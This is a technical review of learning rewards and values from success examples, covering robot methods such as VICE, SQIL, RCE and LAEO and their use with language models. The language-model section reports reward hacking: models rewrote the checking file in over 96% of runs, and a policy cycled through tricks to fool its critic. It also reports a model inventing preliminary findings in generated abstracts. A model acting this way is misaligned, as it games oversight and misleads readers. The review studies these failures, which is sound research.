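The effect is easy to calculate. As before, let q(s) be the share of the examples that show state s, and ρ(s) the share of the policy's states. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both, its best possible output is

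D(s) = q(s) / [q(s) + ρ(s)],

a standard result that Damani, Puri and colleagues also use in *Right in the Right Way* (2026). Take a correct placement of the book that makes up 10% of the examples.

| Share of the policy's states | Classifier output D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.33 | −0.7 |

The book is shelved equally well in every row, but the classifier's output D changes because it depends on how common the state is among the examples compared with the policy's experience. D falls to one half when the state is equally common in both, and falls further if the policy visits it more often. D is therefore not the probability of success, since it can be one half even for a robot that always succeeds.

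In theory this does no harm. A failure that never appears among the examples still gets 0, so successes still score higher. In VICE, an output of one half means only that exp(f) equals π(a | s), and f itself need not fall. But a real network can keep reducing its loss after the two sets match, by memorising the example images or using irrelevant details such as the lighting. Xu and Denil observed this in a simulated lifting task. As training continued, an ordinary adversarial classifier kept rating its training demonstrations as successes, but it rated other demonstrations by the same expert lower and lower. It would presumably rate the agent's own successes lower too.

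Their remedy is *positive-unlabelled learning*. It treats the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, in which a share η are successes. If the classifier is penalised for a high output on every state in the mixture, the total penalty has two parts:

penalty on all states = η × penalty on successes + (1 − η) × penalty on failures.

Only the second part is wanted. Nobody knows which of the agent's states are successes, but the examples can stand in for them. Subtracting η times the penalty on the examples leaves an estimate of the penalty on failures. With R(s) as the classifier's output, the whole loss becomes

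η E_examples[−log R] + E_agent[−log(1 − R)] − η E_examples[−log(1 − R)].

For each state, this loss is lowest at R(s) = ηq(s)/ρ(s). Suppose half of the agent's states are successes, and these are distributed like the examples. The placement that makes up 10% of the examples then makes up 5% of the agent's states, so R is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1, which is the correct value, whereas the ordinary classifier would give 0.67.

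With a flexible network, the estimated penalty on failures can become negative, which a real penalty cannot be, and this leads to overfitting. Xu and Denil therefore use a version that keeps the estimate from falling much below zero.

The experiments used 50 expert demonstrations for lifting an object and 200 for stacking blocks. Every state in these full demonstrations counted as a success. On lifting, the policy came close to the expert's performance and learned faster than one trained with an ordinary adversarial classifier. On stacking, it did much better than the ordinary version but didn't reach the best possible performance. The classifier continued to recognise both training and unseen demonstrations.

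Xu and Denil also used the same loss to counter reward exploitation. They trained a second classifier to recognise states that resemble the scored data, and set the reward to zero for states that did not. In the lifting task, the reward now dropped to zero as soon as the gripper left the camera's view.

All of this depends on η, which nobody measures. Xu and Denil chose it by trial, and 0.5 worked best for lifting. The classifier tended to rate everything as failure at lower values and as success at higher ones. They kept η fixed, although they acknowledge it should rise as the policy improves. If 80% of the agent's states in the example above were successes and η stayed at 0.5, the output for the correct placement would drop from 1 to about 0.63. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also used 0.5 throughout.

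The method also assumes that the examples resemble the agent's own successes, which brings back the problem of the missing frequencies. If the person's photographs mostly show the high shelf and the robot uses the low one, the subtraction removes the penalty from the wrong states, and the robot's real successes still count largely as failures.

### Language models trained on example answers

Researchers still use adversarial rewards to imitate demonstrations, as in *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), and to train language models. They use them for language models because a good answer is often easier to recognise or collect than to score. The usual alternative is a *verifier*, a program that checks each answer, but for many kinds of writing nobody can build one.

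The examples in this work are complete answers, each written for a particular question. They resemble success examples in that they leave out the reasoning behind the answer. But they contain everything the model has to output, whereas a photograph of a shelved book doesn't show the movements the robot has to make.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers, and the critic tries to identify the expert's answer. When the critic judged answers one at a time, they found a version of the one-half problem. Once the policy matches the expert, the critic can only guess, so equally good answers earn 1 or 0 at random. They instead show the critic both answers side by side and let it declare a tie, which earns a fixed partial reward.

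On puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24, this method solved 54.4%, compared with 57.7% for training with a verifier and 40.7% for imitating the expert answers. The gap to the verifier was wider on harder mathematics with a larger model (57.5% against 66.2%). In tests with a smaller model, where the margin of error was about two points, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6% without ties and to 35.4% when the critic trained only on new answers. Without the old answers, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks for fooling the critic. VICE's basic loop has the same weakness, because it takes its negative examples only from the current policy.

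It is less clear whether such a reward teaches a model to give correct answers or only ones that look correct. Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs in programs, with a reward based only on a classifier that compared its fixes with human ones. The model learned to make small edits, as people do, but its fixes were no more often correct. They suggest that the size of an edit is visible in the examples, while correctness is only implicit. When they gave a classifier whole stories, it relied heavily on their length.

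Damani and colleagues' own method, VICE, multiplies the classifier's output by a verifier's result, so an answer has to pass both. They tested it on a number puzzle that the model could cheat on by rewriting the file that checked its work. Models trained with the verifier alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from their starting point. Adding the classifier cut this to 1%, although a tenth of the example answers also cheated. Damani and colleagues suspect that once cheating became common, the classifier learned to recognise it as typical of the model's answers, which would let VICE reject answers that the verifier wrongly accepted.

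Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, got better results without a verifier. They trained a separate judge model, which could be much larger than the model it scored. On multiplying four-digit numbers, their method scored 94.9%, about the same as the 93.8% from training with a verifier, while direct imitation scored 0.5%. On a version of the cheating puzzle, the model scored 87.8% when trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. Judge size may explain much of the disagreement with Damani and colleagues, whose classifier started as a copy of the model it was judging.

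The multiplication results also show that an output near one half can be useful. The judge's accuracy fell towards 50%, yet its scores continued to track how wrong the answers were. Suppose 95% of the model's products are correct. A correct product is identical to the reference answer, so the ideal output for it is 1/(1 + 0.95), or about 0.51. A wrong product never appears among the references, so the ideal output for it is 0. The judge would correctly identify whether an answer came from the references or the model only 52.5% of the time, but it would separate right products from wrong ones perfectly because each question has a single correct answer.

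Bou and colleagues also compared their method with a frozen judge. The task was to write a convincing abstract for a research paper, and all the real examples were biomedical. The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given a real abstract alongside each generated one and told that the real ones were biomedical. The reward it gave rose steadily during training, but by the end 125 of 128 outputs were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept training, almost all the outputs became biomedical and stayed varied. The two judges were different models with different instructions, so freezing may not account for the whole difference.

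In the last experiment, the model wrote abstracts for grant proposals from their titles alone. Biomedical researchers who saw a real and a generated abstract together mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. The later abstracts based their hypotheses on preliminary findings, as real proposals do, but the model had been given no findings, so it must have made them up. The judge could not penalise this, because it was given only the title and the abstract, and an invented result can read just like a real one. Bou and colleagues propose giving both the model and the judge real results.

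## Learning values directly from the examples

An agent that uses a reward classifier must also train a value function on the classifier's output, and its policy chooses actions by those values. Any error in the classifier passes into the values, and the designer has two networks to tune. Several methods instead train the value function directly on the examples, without a classifier.

### A fixed reward of 1 for every example

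*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) introduced the simplest of these methods, soft Q imitation learning, which was designed for demonstrations. Every demonstrated step earns a reward of 1, and every step the agent takes earns 0, however good it is. Each training batch contains equal numbers of both.

Success examples lack the actions and next states that SQIL needs. Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, take the action from the current policy and assume that a success state leads back to itself. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated value of taking action a in state s. Training then moves Q towards two targets:

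- for an example state s*: 1 + γQ(s*, a′)
- for one of the agent's own states s: γQ(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's next action. The first target makes the example states valuable. The second passes that value back to states from which the agent can reach states similar to the examples. This can begin before the agent first succeeds, because every batch contains examples.

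SQIL gives a reward of 0 when the robot shelves a book correctly, but a reward of 1 when the same state appears among the examples. With q(s) and ρ(s) as before, the state's average reward is therefore q(s)/[q(s) + ρ(s)], the same as the ideal output of the classifier in Fu and colleagues' VICE. SQIL has no classifier network, but like VICE it labels the agent's successes as failures, so the effective reward shrinks as the agent improves. Reddy and colleagues note this effect and stop training once the loss settles.

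### Classifying future success

Eysenbach and colleagues also train a classifier in their method, *recursive classification of examples* (RCE). Its output C(s, a) indicates how likely the book is to be on the shelf later if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, rather than whether the book is there now. "Later" means a randomly chosen future step, with nearer steps more likely, as in the definition of example-based control. P(s, a) denotes this probability.

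Imagine two collections of state-action pairs. The positives come from occasions that led to success, and the negatives are a random sample of all the agent's experience. Suppose the pair (s, a) makes up a share d of the experience. By Bayes' rule, it makes up a share dP(s, a)/P̄ of the positives, where P̄ is the overall probability of future success. If each positive counts with weight P̄ and each negative with weight 1, the best possible classifier is

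C = dP / (dP + d) = P / (P + 1).

The share d cancels, and rearranging gives

C / (1 − C) = P.

The ratio on the left is the classifier's *odds*. When success is certain, the odds are 1 and the classifier's output is only 0.5, because the negatives are sampled from all pairs, including those that led to success.

Training this classifier directly would mean maximising

P̄ × E_positives[log C] + E_data[log(1 − C)],

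where E is an average over the collection named. But nobody has the positives, since the examples show only finished states and the agent may never have succeeded. Three steps turn the expression into one that the available data can train.

1. Replace the average over positives with an average over all experience, weighted by P. This is Bayes' rule again, and it gives E_data[P log C + log(1 − C)]. The positives are gone, but P is still unknown.
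2. Split P into success now and success later: P(s, a) = (1 − γ)P(success | s) + γE[P(s′, a′)].
3. Replace both unknown parts. Averaging over experience with weight P(success | s) is the same, up to a constant, as averaging over the success examples. This holds if the person visited each state as often as the robot did. For success later, use the classifier's own odds at the next step, w = C(s′, a′)/[1 − C(s′, a′)].

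The result needs only the examples and the agent's record of its steps:

(1 − γ) E_examples[log C] + E_data[γw log C + log(1 − C)].

The first term pushes the output towards 1 on the examples. The last pushes it towards 0 on everything the agent has done, and the middle one pushes it back up wherever the next step looks promising. The last two terms combine into an ordinary classification loss with weight 1 + γw and the target

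y = γw / (1 + γw).

So if the next step has odds of 1, the target with γ = 0.9 is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47.

In terms of the odds, the best classifier satisfies

C(s, a)/[1 − C(s, a)] = (1 − γ)P(success | s) + γE[C(s′, a′)/(1 − C(s′, a′))].

This has the form of a *Bellman equation*, which relates the values of successive states. The odds take the place of the value, and (1 − γ)P(success | s) takes the place of the reward. The algorithm never computes that reward, because training on the examples has the same effect.

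The agent repeatedly records an attempt, draws a batch of examples and a batch of past steps, computes w, updates the classifier and adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher C. The examples again need actions. In theory, these should come from the average of all the policies that collected the data, but Eysenbach and colleagues take them from the current policy, which worked at least as well in their tests.

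### A chain of three states

Suppose the robot moves from A to B to G, where G is a success state that it never leaves, and γ is 0.9. At G, the odds P satisfy P = 0.1 + 0.9P, so P = 1. B is one step before G, so its odds are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and A's are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The table shows how the odds approach these values when they all start at 0 and each update applies the Bellman equation once to every state.

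| | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds after 1 update | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Odds after 2 updates | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Odds after 3 updates | 0.081 | 0.171 | 0.271 |
| Odds after 10 updates | 0.461 | 0.551 | 0.651 |
| Final odds | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Final classifier output C | 0.448 | 0.474 | 0.5 |

Information about success spreads back one state per update, and the figure for G itself closes only a tenth of its remaining gap each time. With the more usual γ of 0.99, it would close only a hundredth. To speed this up, Eysenbach and colleagues average the target above with a second one that uses the odds ten steps ahead. Such *n-step returns* carry information back ten steps at once and substantially improved results on pushing an object and opening a drawer.

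The derivation puts a constant, p_U(success), in front of the examples term, but the final loss omits it because its value is unknown. This divides all the odds by that constant. In the chain, if the robot's data contain A, B and G equally often, the constant is one third, and the learned odds are 2.43, 2.7 and 3 instead of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The outputs become 0.71, 0.73 and 0.75. Their order is the same, so the policy is the same, but an output of 0.75 can't be read as a 75% probability. Eysenbach and colleagues expected outputs between 0 and 0.5 and tried forcing the classifier to stay in that range, which made no noticeable difference to performance.

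### What the proofs cover

Eysenbach and colleagues prove two main results about the method. First, in the *tabular* setting, where the algorithm stores a separate number for every state and action instead of using a neural network, the expected updates match those of a standard algorithm, value iteration, with the reward (1 − γ)P(success | s), so they converge. Second, if the classifier is the best possible one for the current policy, switching to the action with the highest classifier output in every state can't lower the probability of success.

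Both results assume that the person's visits match the robot's data and that those data are fixed. Because the experiments use neural networks and keep adding data from a changing policy, the proofs don't guarantee that training will converge in them. The proofs do show that the method is designed to learn the right quantity, unlike some alternatives. For instance, a reward equal to how common a state is among the examples favours states the person visited often, regardless of how likely those states were to count as successes.

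### How well RCE worked

The main experiments used seven simulated tasks with 200 success states each. In five, a robot arm had to open a drawer, push an object, lift an object, put a lid on a box or move an object between bins. In the other two, a simulated hand had to open a door or hammer a nail. Eysenbach and colleagues compared RCE with VICE, with DAC, a later adversarial method that can reuse old data, with two learned rewards from the positive-unlabelled family, and with SQIL. They also froze the reward in some of these methods. They gave every method only the success states and used the tasks' hand-written rewards only to measure performance.

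RCE did best on all seven tasks. None of the other methods made any progress on bin picking or hammering. SQIL was the strongest of the other methods, but it made progress only on the two easiest tasks.

Three more tasks used camera images: reaching for an object in a random position, reaching for one of random size, and clearing an object off a table. The random-size task is the generalisation test described earlier, where RCE succeeded even though the robot could not recreate the example images. The object's radius varied by a factor of two between attempts and its height by a factor of nine. The other methods made some progress on both reaching tasks, but more slowly than RCE, and only RCE made progress on clearing the table.

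Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that RCE learned faster because it doesn't learn a separate reward. They note that SQIL, which doesn't either, was the fastest of the other methods on the reaching tasks. But they ran SQIL without n-step returns, which RCE used and which had greatly affected its performance. Ablett and colleagues later added n-step returns to SQIL and reran the comparison in the original code, and the two methods performed almost identically. SQIL with its original squared-error loss did better than both on average. RCE's more careful derivation therefore has little measured advantage over SQIL's fixed reward of 1.

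The door and hammer tasks are also flawed as evidence because, as Ablett and colleagues found, several methods could earn high returns on them by exploiting the simulator. For example, a policy could hit the door handle without grasping it or throw the hammer. A success state doesn't rule out throwing the hammer, because it shows only the nail and the hammer afterwards. The policies became more skilful when Ablett and colleagues limited each action to a small change of position.

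Like RCE, SQIL did worse with complete expert demonstrations than with success states, although Reddy and colleagues designed it for demonstrations. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that SQIL may be solving a form of example-based control.

They also report two limits of RCE. First, the classifier's outputs are poorly calibrated in ways the missing constant doesn't explain. In bin picking the predictions were too low, so the researchers had to take the higher of two networks' estimates instead of the usual lower one. Second, RCE failed on image versions of the seven main tasks, as did every method they compared it with. They hypothesize that learning values from the next step's estimate is hard when the input is an image. They kept the image network's weights random throughout, because training them often gave worse results.

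### When the values rise too high

Learning values directly removes the reward classifier that a policy could exploit, but the value function can have false positives too. In SQIL with γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in a success state forever earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so no state can have a true value above 100. The neural network's estimates aren't limited to that range. Suppose it outputs 130 for an unfamiliar state in which the gripper holds two blocks at once. The state before it then gets a target of 0.99 × 130, or about 129, which is also higher than any real success, so the policy tries to pick up both blocks. Reaching the two-block state corrects the error only slowly, because the new target depends on the estimate for the next state, which may be just as inflated.

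Ablett and colleagues ran into this problem while trying to speed up exploration. Besides the main task, they gave the agent examples of simple auxiliary tasks: reaching for, grasping, lifting and releasing an object. Each task had its own policy and value function. A scheduler switched between the policies several times in each attempt, for instance from reaching to lifting to the main task, and every value function learned from all the data. This made the agent's behavior far more varied. In their block-handling tasks, however, performance rose and then fell as training continued.

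To find out why, they took agents partway through learning two of these tasks, restacking blocks and inserting one in a slot. They compared the value of each state the agent visited with the average value of the success examples. No state should have a value above that average, but some did, such as holding both blocks or nearly inserting the wrong one. The policies went to these states instead of the goal.

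Their repair adds a penalty to the loss:

λ E_data[max(Q(s, a) − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q(s, a), 0)²].

Q_max is the average estimated value of the success examples, and Q_min is the lowest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. The penalty is zero while a value stays between these limits and grows with the square of its distance outside them. Performance was the same with the penalty's strength λ set to 1, 10 or 100. With the penalty, the values stayed below those of the examples and performance no longer declined. Two existing methods for restraining values, one that shrinks all of them and one that lowers those of unfamiliar actions, produced no successes in the same setting.

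A penalty like this can remove only impossible values. If the true value of a success is 100, a failure with an estimate of 95 incurs no penalty, and the policy may still choose it over a success that is hard to reach. RCE wouldn't benefit from the penalty, because its target γw/(1 + γw) is always below the target of 1 for the examples. But its odds have no upper limit (an output of 0.99 means odds of 99).

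The full method, VPACE, combines the auxiliary tasks with the penalty. Ablett and colleagues tested it on 19 simulated tasks with 200 examples each, and it learned faster than SQIL, RCE and DAC, especially on the hardest tasks. On a real arm with 50 examples per task, it learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL learned neither. Collecting the real examples took less than a minute. A printed marker gave the position of the drawer or door, though, so the robot didn't have to interpret whole images.

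Cutting the number of simulated examples from 200 to 100 had little effect. With 10, performance dropped considerably on insertion, but the agent still restacked blocks far better than the other methods did with 200. Adding states from full demonstrations lowered the best performance. Ablett and colleagues suspect this is because the agent then earns the same reward for intermediate states as for finished ones. An agent trained on the true success signal, without examples, never succeeded at either task.

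Part of this gain comes from extra information, since someone has to define the auxiliary tasks and supply examples of each. The gain isn't evidence against learned rewards, because when Ablett and colleagues replaced VPACE's fixed reward with DAC's learned one, it took longer but eventually did about as well, while RCE with the same auxiliary tasks often did far worse. All their tasks had roughly one kind of finished state, and they say it is unclear how well the method would work with several. The bookshelf task, with its two gaps, has more than one.

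### Learning from recorded data

The methods above let the robot practise, but in the *offline* setting it must learn from only a fixed set of recordings, perhaps of other robots or earlier experiments, and some success examples. *Contrastive Example-Based Control* (Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this setting called LAEO, short for learning to achieve examples offline.

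LAEO starts by training the kind of contrastive model described earlier for single goals on the recordings. For a possible future state s_f, the model's output is

f(s, a, s_f) = log [p(s_f later | s, a) / p(s_f)].

This training uses no success examples. They come in afterwards, when the value of an action is the average of exp f over all of them:

Q(s, a) = c/(1 − γ) × E_examples[exp f(s, a, s*)],

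where c is an unknown constant that doesn't affect which action is best. This follows from the same assumption about visits that RCE makes.

In the chain above, with A, B and G equally common, the probability of being in G later is 0.81 from A. Dividing this by one third, the share of states that are G, gives 2.43. The same calculation gives 2.7 for B and 3 for G. These are the same odds that RCE would learn from this data. RCE builds its estimate from its own estimate for the next step, which can feed errors back into training, whereas LAEO compares real pairs of earlier and later states, so an overestimate cannot spread.

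The drawback of this stability is that LAEO's values describe what happened under the policy that made the recordings, not under the best policy. Suppose one action leads to a state where the recorded robot succeeded 30% of the time because it often fumbled, although a careful robot would always succeed. Another leads to a state where the recorded robot succeeded 50% of the time, which is the best any robot could do. LAEO prefers the second action. It improves on the recorded behaviour only once, and Hatch and colleagues say that this may not give the best policy. They also add a term that rewards the policy for imitating recorded actions, which keeps it away from actions the data don't cover.

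LAEO was tested on six simulated tasks, two of which used images as input. Between 45% and 50% of the recorded attempts had succeeded. The comparison methods first learned a reward from the examples, then used it to label the recordings for an offline algorithm. LAEO and the comparison methods did about equally well at reaching and at closing a drawer. LAEO did clearly better at opening a window and at pushing an object (from either positions or images). It still matched or beat the comparison methods when only 8% to 12% of the recorded attempts had succeeded.

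In the image version of the pushing task, LAEO did as well with one success example as with 200, while the learned reward (labelled ORIL in the chart) got worse as the number fell. Hatch and colleagues had predicted this, because a reward classifier has to learn from the few success examples, whereas LAEO's network learns from the many recordings. LAEO's success rate also kept rising as the recordings increased from about 4,000 attempts to about 300,000, while that of the learned reward levelled off. When the researchers moved the camera so that the gripper hid the object during the push, LAEO succeeded 51.9% of the time and the learned reward 33.9%.

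One example can be enough for a pushing task if the finished states are all much alike. A shortcut in the published version could fail on tasks with several different outcomes, because Hatch and colleagues averaged f instead of exp f in nearly all their experiments. Suppose a book can go in either of two gaps on a shelf, and reaching for the left gap makes the left-hand examples 10 times as likely and the right-hand ones a hundredth as likely. Averaging exp f gives about 5, well above the value of 1 for hovering in the middle, which changes neither likelihood. Averaging f, the logarithm of these ratios, and converting back gives only about 0.3, so hovering would look better than shelving the book.

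One test of LAEO used the exact average again and varied the position of the drawer to be closed. LAEO did better than a goal-conditioned policy that averaged over the same examples, even for drawer positions missing from the training data, although its success rate was lowest for positions outside the training range.

Hatch and colleagues left SQIL and RCE out of their comparison, saying that nobody had yet adapted them to offline data. But *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) had already combined RCE with an offline algorithm. This combination solved three of the paper's four tasks, though its performance fluctuated during training, and failed to open a microwave. The paper's own method, SMODICE, solved all four. It treats the examples as coming from an expert who can teleport to a success state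 in one step, and it searches the recordings for behaviour that spends its time in similar states. SMODICE isn't a pure case of learning values directly, because it trains a classifier before the value function.

Value functions in this setting can also fail when the recordings have gaps. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, deleted steps from recorded attempts, from one in 20 up to every other one, and SMODICE's values often diverged. In its loss, one term normally pushes each state's value up and another pushes it down. If a step is missing, only one of them remains, and nothing stops the value from growing. They replaced the value function with a discounted sum of classifier scores along each recording, which stayed largely stable. (These tests used a full demonstration to define the task, not isolated success states.)

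### Recent versions

Recent work still predicts future success but often changes what the person supplies. *π∗0.6* (2025) trains a large robot policy that takes instructions in words. Someone marks each whole attempt as a success or a failure, and the value function learns to predict the negative of the number of steps left until success. A state 50 steps from the end of a successful attempt gets −50, and failed attempts get a large negative value. The method needs labeled attempts, including some successes, instead of example states.

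*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) is closer to RCE. It trains a network to predict the probability of ending near a goal, given the current state and action. The training target is a learned measure of how similar the final state was to the goal, so an attempt that ended nearby still gets partial credit. That measure can be wrong in the same way as a success classifier.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses everything the robot has done so far in an attempt to estimate the likelihood of eventual success, then turns that estimate into a reward. The estimate changes most at moments that matter for the outcome, such as a harmful mistake or a recovery from one, whereas a measure of progress tends to change more evenly.

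Later work using LAEO's contrastive approach mostly deals with single goals. *ViSA* (2026) adds artificial samples of states the robot seldom visits, which helped most on harder versions of pushing and pick-and-place tasks. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) addresses the restriction to one recorded policy with a model that predicts the futures of a whole family of policies, so a new task requires choosing a policy from the family rather than retraining. Hatch and colleagues had tried a simpler form of this reuse. A LAEO model trained only on recordings of closing a drawer had some success on six tasks, including opening the drawer, with one example of each.

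### Choosing between a value and a reward

A reward depends only on the task, while a value also depends on the robot performing it. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, makes this point about training targets based on future return. A classifier that recognises a shelved book can in principle be used with another arm, or with the same arm after it has improved. A value function trained on a clumsy arm would be wrong for a skilful one. This is a good reason to learn a reward when the same task description will be used on several robots.

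A reward is also easier to check and correct than a value. A person can tell from a photograph of a book in mid-air that the task isn't done, but not what the image's value should be, because that depends on what the robot will do next. If the robot finds a false positive, its designer can add that image to the classifier's negative examples. Adding negative examples to RCE was less useful. When Eysenbach and colleagues used starting states as known failures, performance stayed about the same on hammering and got worse on door opening.

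Learning values directly makes most sense for one robot and one task, with few success examples and plenty of unlabelled experience. If that experience is already recorded, LAEO is the better supported choice, particularly if the examples all show similar results. If the robot can practise, SQIL with n-step returns and a limit on its values is simpler than RCE and has done at least as well. For the bookshelf robot, which works from images and has two gaps to choose from, Singh and colleagues' classifier has been tested directly, but neither of these options has.

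## Rewarding progress before the first success

Success examples show a robot where to finish, but a robot that has never been near the goal also needs some sign that it is getting closer. VICE relied on its classifier for this, because the classifier's output often rises gradually as the robot approaches the examples. Training does not guarantee this, and the output can also rise as the robot moves in the wrong direction.

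### Flat rewards and false slopes

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows both problems in a small maze. The agent is a point that starts in the top left corner and has to follow a zigzag corridor to the bottom right, where all the success examples are. As in VICE, the classifier trains on the examples as successes and on the agent's own states as failures.

Until the agent reaches the goal, the two sets don't overlap, so a neural network can separate them perfectly. If trained to convergence, it draws a sharp boundary between them and gives nearly zero to every state the agent has visited. The agent then gets about the same reward halfway along the corridor as in its starting corner.

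The usual remedy is to make the classifier less certain, for example by penalising large weights, ending training early or blending pairs of training inputs. The output then rises smoothly towards the goal, but it follows straight-line distance and ignores the walls. A point just across the last wall from the goal gets a high reward, even though the agent would have to take a long route from there, starting through places with lower rewards. According to Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), a plain-language account by the researchers, the agent gets stuck at this point and never explores beyond the wall.

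Even a perfect classifier can mislead an agent. *Learning from Guided Play* (2023) gives an example with six states, in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for every demonstrated step and −1 for every other step. The agent learns to avoid two intermediate states because they can lead to a penalised one. It jumps straight to the state where it can keep collecting the reward, although the jump loses 5 points under the true reward. A simulated arm made a similar mistake when stacking blocks. Dropping the block brought such large penalties that the arm learned only to reach for the second block, not to stack. Ablett and colleagues say the problem is worse when the agent has only success examples.

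*PAKT* gives the robot a reward of 1 when the classifier's output is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise. This avoids intermediate rewards that could mislead the robot, but it also leaves the robot without guidance before its first success.

Another option is to add a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Ablett and colleagues tried this with SQIL, using random network distillation. This method trains one network to predict the output of a fixed random network. The bonus is the prediction error, which tends to be large for unfamiliar states. Adding it did not improve on plain SQIL. The researchers suspect it drew the policy away from the task, since a state can be new without being closer to success.

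### Trying both labels

Li and colleagues instead change how the classifier treats states it knows little about. They use *conditional normalised maximum likelihood* (CNML), which finds the reward for a state s as follows:

1. Add s to the training data as a success and refit the classifier. Let p₁ be the probability of success that the refitted classifier gives s.
2. Take that copy out, add s as a failure and refit again. Let p₀ be the probability of failure that this second classifier gives s.
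3. Set the reward to r(s) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

If s is unlike anything in the data, a flexible classifier can fit either label to it without disturbing its other predictions, so p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1 and the reward is about one half. If s lies among hundreds of recorded failures, the classifier can't easily fit a success label to it. For example, if p₁ is 0.05 and p₀ is 0.99, the reward is about 0.05. CNML therefore gives a low reward only where there is evidence of failure. In theory, it minimises the worst-case shortfall against a learner that has the true labels but no information about which point it will have to classify.

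The calculation is exact in the tabular case, where the classifier stores a separate probability for each state. Let G be the number of times s occurs among the success examples, and N the number of times the agent has visited it. The best-fitting probability of success is the share of labels that are successes. Adding one success gives p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), and adding one failure gives p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). The denominators cancel, which leaves

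r(s) = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2).

| State | G | N | Ordinary classifier, G/(N + G) | CNML reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1/2 |
| The same state after 1 visit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| The same state after 8 visits | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1/10 |
| Example state before any visit | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Example state after 10 visits | 10 | 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If a state isn't among the success examples, an ordinary classifier gives it almost no reward after one visit, while conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML) lowers its reward gradually. The CNML reward is 1/(N + 2), where N is the number of visits to that state. This is a standard kind of count-based exploration bonus.

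The last row shows a problem that VICE also has. The agent's successes count as failures, so after ten visits the goal's reward is no higher than that of a state the agent has never seen. After 100 visits it would be 11/112, slightly less than that of the failed state visited eight times. In practice, Li and colleagues train the classifier on equal numbers of successes from the examples and failures from the agent's record. N then reflects a state's share of the agent's experience, not the raw number of visits. A goal state that makes up 10% of both sets keeps a reward of about one half however long training lasts.

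### What similar states add

In the tabular case, every unvisited state outside the examples gets the same reward of one half, so the agent searches without direction. A neural network also generalizes from similar states. An unvisited state near the examples is easy to fit as a success and hard to fit as a failure, so its reward is above one half. The reverse is true near the recorded failures, where the reward falls below one half. The reward therefore rises towards the examples, even across unvisited states.

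This slope can also lead the agent to the wrong side of a wall. Unlike with a smoothed classifier, though, the reward there falls as the agent spends time at that spot and recorded failures accumulate, until unexplored parts of the corridor have a higher reward.

Similarity is useful only if states that look alike are also a few steps apart. Li and colleagues tested this by dividing the maze into a 16 by 16 grid and shuffling the coordinates, so they no longer showed which squares were neighbours. Their method still solved the maze in most runs, as expected from the counting formula, but it did better with the original coordinates. VICE did not solve the shuffled maze.

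### Making the refits affordable

Refitting a network twice for every state is slow. On the maze, one reward took about 15 seconds to compute, so 1,000 training steps would have taken more than four hours. According to Robohub, training a single agent takes over a month. An earlier approximation, from *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (Zhou and Levine, 2020), used Bayesian inference to avoid the full refits, but Robohub reports that it often scaled poorly on these problems.

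The refits have a lot in common, because each uses the same data plus one extra point. Li and colleagues exploit this with *meta-learning*, which here means training a network to be quick to retrain. They draw states from the data and make two practice problems from each, one with the state added as a success and one with it added as a failure. For each problem, the network takes one step of gradient descent from its starting weights θ:

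θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where L is the classification loss on the data with the added point and α is the step size. Meta-training adjusts θ so that the loss at θ′ is as low as possible, averaged over all the practice problems. To find the reward for a new state, the method takes one such step for each label and normalises the two results. This takes about 0.009 seconds. An ordinary classifier needs 0.0004 seconds, but 1,000 steps of maze training still take only 39 seconds compared with 24.

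To improve the approximation, Li and colleagues put the added point in every batch with a reduced weight. Otherwise, in a data set of 2,048 points divided into batches of 32, it would appear in only one batch in 64. They also give more weight to data close to the added point, and for each task they tuned the distance at which this weight drops to a tenth. They use the straight-line distance between lists of coordinates. A robot that sees the bookshelf through a camera would need another measure of closeness, because the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor guide to how far the book is from the gap.

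### Seven simulated tasks

The experiments covered two mazes, three tasks for a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" walking through a maze, and a 16-joint hand repositioning an object on a table. The arm had to push a puck, open a door to 45 degrees or raise a ball to a point high above the table. Each task had 150 success examples and five training runs. All the experiments ran in simulation. The classifier received positions, not images, and for the hand it received only the object's position.

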